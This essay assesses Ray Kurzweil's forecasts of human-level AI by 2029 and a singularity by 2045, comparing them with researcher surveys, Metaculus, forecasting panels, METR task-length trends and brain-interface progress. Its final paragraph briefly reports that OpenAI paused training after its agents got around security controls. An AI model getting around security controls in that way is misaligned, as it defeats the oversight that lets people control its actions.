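AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, asking when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. In 2016, 352 researchers collectively gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. In 2022 the date was still about 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the date had dropped to 2047 in a survey of 2,778 researchers, which Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

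This helped the 2029 forecast less than the change in the median suggests. In 2016 the researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2025, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2027. For both surveys, a straight line from that point to the year with even odds gives a chance of about 14 per cent by 2029.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the researchers gave even odds by 2116, almost seventy years after their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. Such machines could presumably do every job, so there is no obvious reason for such a large gap.

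Forecasters on Metaculus, where anyone can take part, give much earlier dates. In September 2025, they put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. But their dates have sometimes moved later. According to jdinkla, a personal page that tracks AI forecasts, the median for "weakly general AI" was October 2027 in December 2025 and August 2028 in late July 2026. That question requires a system to pass a Turing test like the Loebner Prize's, among other conditions, so the date can move later simply because nobody holds such a test. The July median for a stronger system, which must also pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car, was October 2032.

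The slowest recent forecast comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. In June 2026, its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median dates for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. AGI here means a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical panelist thought 80 per cent likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent.

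| Forecast | Made | What must happen | Median | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | about 14% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | the same | 2047 | about 14% |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | a pass in a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | April 2029 | a little over half |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | weakly general AI | August 2028 | more than half |
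| Metaculus | July 2026 | general AI, including robotics | October 2032 | less than half |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | well under half |

The panel may be too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's AGI question is also indirect, since it asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after a reader found an error in how it had presented a similarly framed question.

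Individual forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows a small group who publish and update their AGI dates. They moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and towards later ones in 2025, when only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also published the data, defines AGI as the point when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The author chose forecasters whose records he trusted, and many of them probably read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

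### What changed people's minds

METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most influential measures of their progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later updates give about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The length doubled nearly eight times in 35 months.

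Extending this trend gives a date close to Kurzweil's 2029. In spring 2026, METR put the next leading model, an early version of Claude Mythos, at 16 hours or more. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take seven more doublings. Models would get there in mid-2028 at one doubling every four months, or in spring 2030 at one every seven months, the average pace between 2019 and 2025.

Kurzweil never had a measure like this for software, but it has limits. A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for many jobs, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. METR also considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can yet check whether the trend has continued.

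People also moved their dates because AI began to do more AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

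These figures come from companies with an interest in impressive results, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of the work. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it.

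### What Kurzweil now means by human level

Kurzweil has kept the year 2029 but changed what he expects to happen by then. His 1999 forecast was about the Turing test. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he had predicted both the test and AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". His 2024 book sets a higher standard. Losey (2024) explains in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* that Kurzweil requires an AI to match the top experts in every field, which no single person has ever done.

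He described this standard again in January 2026 on Peter Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots. According to Raydata's notes on the episode (2026), he defined AGI as expertise in thousands of fields combined with the ability to connect insights across them. A summary from Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* adds that he no longer defines human level by the Turing test, because a machine that passes it only matches an ordinary person. His 2024 book contradicts this, arguing that by the time a machine passes the test, it will already surpass the best people in most fields.

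The higher standard makes the forecast bolder but harder to check. The wager has judges and a rule for passing, but nobody has listed the thousands of fields or said how to test a machine in them. Kurzweil seems to rely on general agreement instead. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he rejected Elon Musk's date of 2026 because people would not yet be convinced, and added, "By 2029, I think everyone will accept it." He now expects the argument over AGI to last three or four years, although in 1990 he expected the argument over whether machines could pass the Turing test to last several decades.

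Kurzweil sounds at least as confident as before. The Korean news report *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026) describes his appearance in April 2026 at HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco. He granted that the definition of AGI may be vague, but said AGI would certainly arrive by 2029. He is writing a book for publication that year, with a title that translates as "AGI Is Here!"

There are now several definitions, so Kurzweil could be right under one and wrong under another. The 1999 version is the fairest one to grade the forecast by, because it is the one that would earn him credit for foresight.

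### Does a plausible date support the method?

Some journalists already treat the date as largely confirmed. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, says there is currently no evidence against Kurzweil's timetable. But 2029 has not arrived, and the surveys above are evidence against the timetable. Orf also writes that Kurzweil expected AGI in 2029 because computers would then reach a trillion operations per second. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy that speed in 2009.

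If human-level AI arrives in 2029, luck could explain part of Kurzweil's success. Suppose twenty people each pick a year at random from his 1990 window of 2020 to 2070. Each has about a 10 per cent chance of landing within two years of the right date, provided it isn't near the edge of the window. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. We would learn almost nothing about that person's method by singling them out afterwards.

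Kurzweil has a good answer to this. He was already the best-known forecaster of human-level AI decades before his date, so nobody picked him after the event, and the 10 per cent figure is the fairer one for him. But he wasn't the only person extrapolating from hardware. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030.

We can estimate how much a correct date should raise confidence in a forecasting method. Suppose a sound method would come within two years of the correct date half the time, and a guess would do so 10 per cent of the time. A hit is then five times more likely if the method is sound. Someone who first thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the method was sound should now put the chance at about 56 per cent. This increase is justified only if the method produced the date.

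Kurzweil reached 2029 by adding about nine years for software to the date he got from the law of accelerating returns. If 2029 proves correct, that would mostly be evidence of his good judgement about software.

Hardware fell behind Kurzweil's curve, and engineers didn't develop their software by copying the brain, which he had expected them to do. If his 2029 date still proves right, larger budgets and a different technique will have made up for these errors. His mixed record on other dated predictions also gives his method little support.

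He deserves more credit for the general idea that cheap computing would matter most. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* recounts a Computerworld interview in which he expected a "gradual price/performance revolution" to make it practical for computers to handle speech, images and much else. He also estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the brain is devoted to recognising patterns and acquiring skills. Both ideas fit modern AI well, because neural networks learn patterns from examples and need a lot of computing to do it.

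Kurzweil also made his forecast early. If human-level AI arrives before 2045, his date will have been closer than the median AI researchers gave in 2016, even though they had seventeen more years of evidence. His accounts of the experts who disagreed with him are less reliable. In 2014 he recalled that the consensus at a Stanford conference was that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, if it ever came. On the 2026 podcast, according to Raydata, he said the experts had agreed it would happen but thought it would take a hundred years.

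People often praise Kurzweil for keeping the same date, 2029, for more than 25 years. This took some courage when most experts disagreed, but he also kept it when chips fell behind his curve and brain scanning fell behind his schedule. If the date had depended on those trends, he should have moved it. He didn't, which suggests that he had other reasons for believing in it or was reluctant to change it.

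The best new evidence for Kurzweil's law would come from AI research, because companies now use AI models to write much of the code for their successors. If this shortens the time between advances without a matching rise in spending and staff, it would support the feedback he described much better than the arrival of human-level AI in 2029 would on its own. So far the companies have shown that AI does more of the work, but not that this has sped up progress.

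### What 2045 still requires

If AI reached human level in 2029, sixteen years would remain until 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. For that forecast to come true, engineers would have to build devices that exchange information with very large numbers of neurons, prove them safe, and connect them to computers that add useful thinking. Many people would then have to agree to use them.

In 2005 Kurzweil chose the mid-2040s because he expected machines to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains by then. According to Losey, his 2024 book gives another reason in its closing dialogue, where a character named Cassandra warns that the American drug regulator could delay brain nanobots, and Kurzweil answers that this is why he put the singularity in the 2040s. Allowing for regulators is sensible, but it has nothing to do with the billionfold ratio. As with 2029, he has kept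 the date but changed his argument for it.

Brain interfaces have made some progress. The book discusses Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which had put an implant in its first user by 2024, and an abandoned Facebook project to turn brain activity into words. Devices like these show that people can control a computer with brain signals. Kurzweil needs something much more ambitious, an added layer of neurons in the cloud that works as part of the person's own thinking. He predicts that within about a decade, simple interfaces will affect daily life much as smartphones do now. That forecast should be fairly easy to judge by the mid-2030s.

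Kurzweil's nanobots are further behind. In 2005 he expected them to begin connecting brains to computers in the 2020s. At HumanX, according to 이, he expected AI to enter the brain without surgery in the mid to late 2030s. That forecast has slipped by about ten years, but his date for the singularity is still 2045, which leaves much less time between the two. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, rightly notes that these are predictions, not demonstrated abilities. Kurzweil also has a stake in the field as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-interface company, according to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

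He has also become less consistent about how much the merger must achieve. In the 2024 book, he predicts that when people's minds connect to the cloud in the 2030s, the machine part will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. On the podcast, as quoted by TeamDay, he defined the singularity as the point when "we'll all be at least a thousand times more intelligent" and expected it within ten years, which would be about 2036. Raydata's notes on the same conversation also give the thousandfold figure, but with a date of 2045.

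Going from a thousandfold increase to a millionfold one takes about ten doublings, or 13 years at the rate in Kurzweil's latest book. To reach a millionfold by 2045, people would need to reach a thousandfold by about 2032, before he now expects the non-surgical connection to be available. Extra computing capacity makes someone more intelligent only if the brain can use it, and nobody has shown that it can.

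Some people may not want to merge even if it works. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Fortune that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves could end their own lives without knowing it. Kurzweil replies in effect that extending ourselves is what makes us human. This may persuade people who share his view of human nature, but it doesn't address whether a particular person survives the process.

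AI could also transform the world long before anyone merges with it. In 2026, Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, estimated that artificial superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) would arrive between 2028 and 2050, with a median of 2039, assuming no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown. If Sentinel is right, a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen before 2045 without one in Kurzweil's sense.

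In Kurzweil's dialogue, Cassandra suggests that AI might stop dealing with people because they communicate too slowly. Kurzweil answers that people could keep up by using immersive virtual reality until nanobots are ready. This is a weak answer because virtual reality doesn't make the brain faster, and by his own figures brains run at several hundred cycles per second and computers at several billion.

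Others doubt that AI could transform the physical world so quickly. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is the bottleneck for only a few things. His company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he describes wrong parts, random failures and three-week shipments from China. Making a chip takes about three months, however clever its designer is. These delays are a good argument against a transformation within weeks, but a weaker one against 2045, because the sixteen years from 2029 allow 64 successive chip-making cycles. Testing implants in people will probably limit progress more, since doctors may need years to find out whether an implant causes harm.

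Companies or governments could also slow AI down deliberately. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents got around security controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved alignment well enough to keep training. A pause of a year or two could easily make Kurzweil's 2029 forecast wrong, because it leaves little room for delay. The pause would matter less for his 2045 forecast unless it also slowed the development of brain interfaces, which that forecast depends on in any case.
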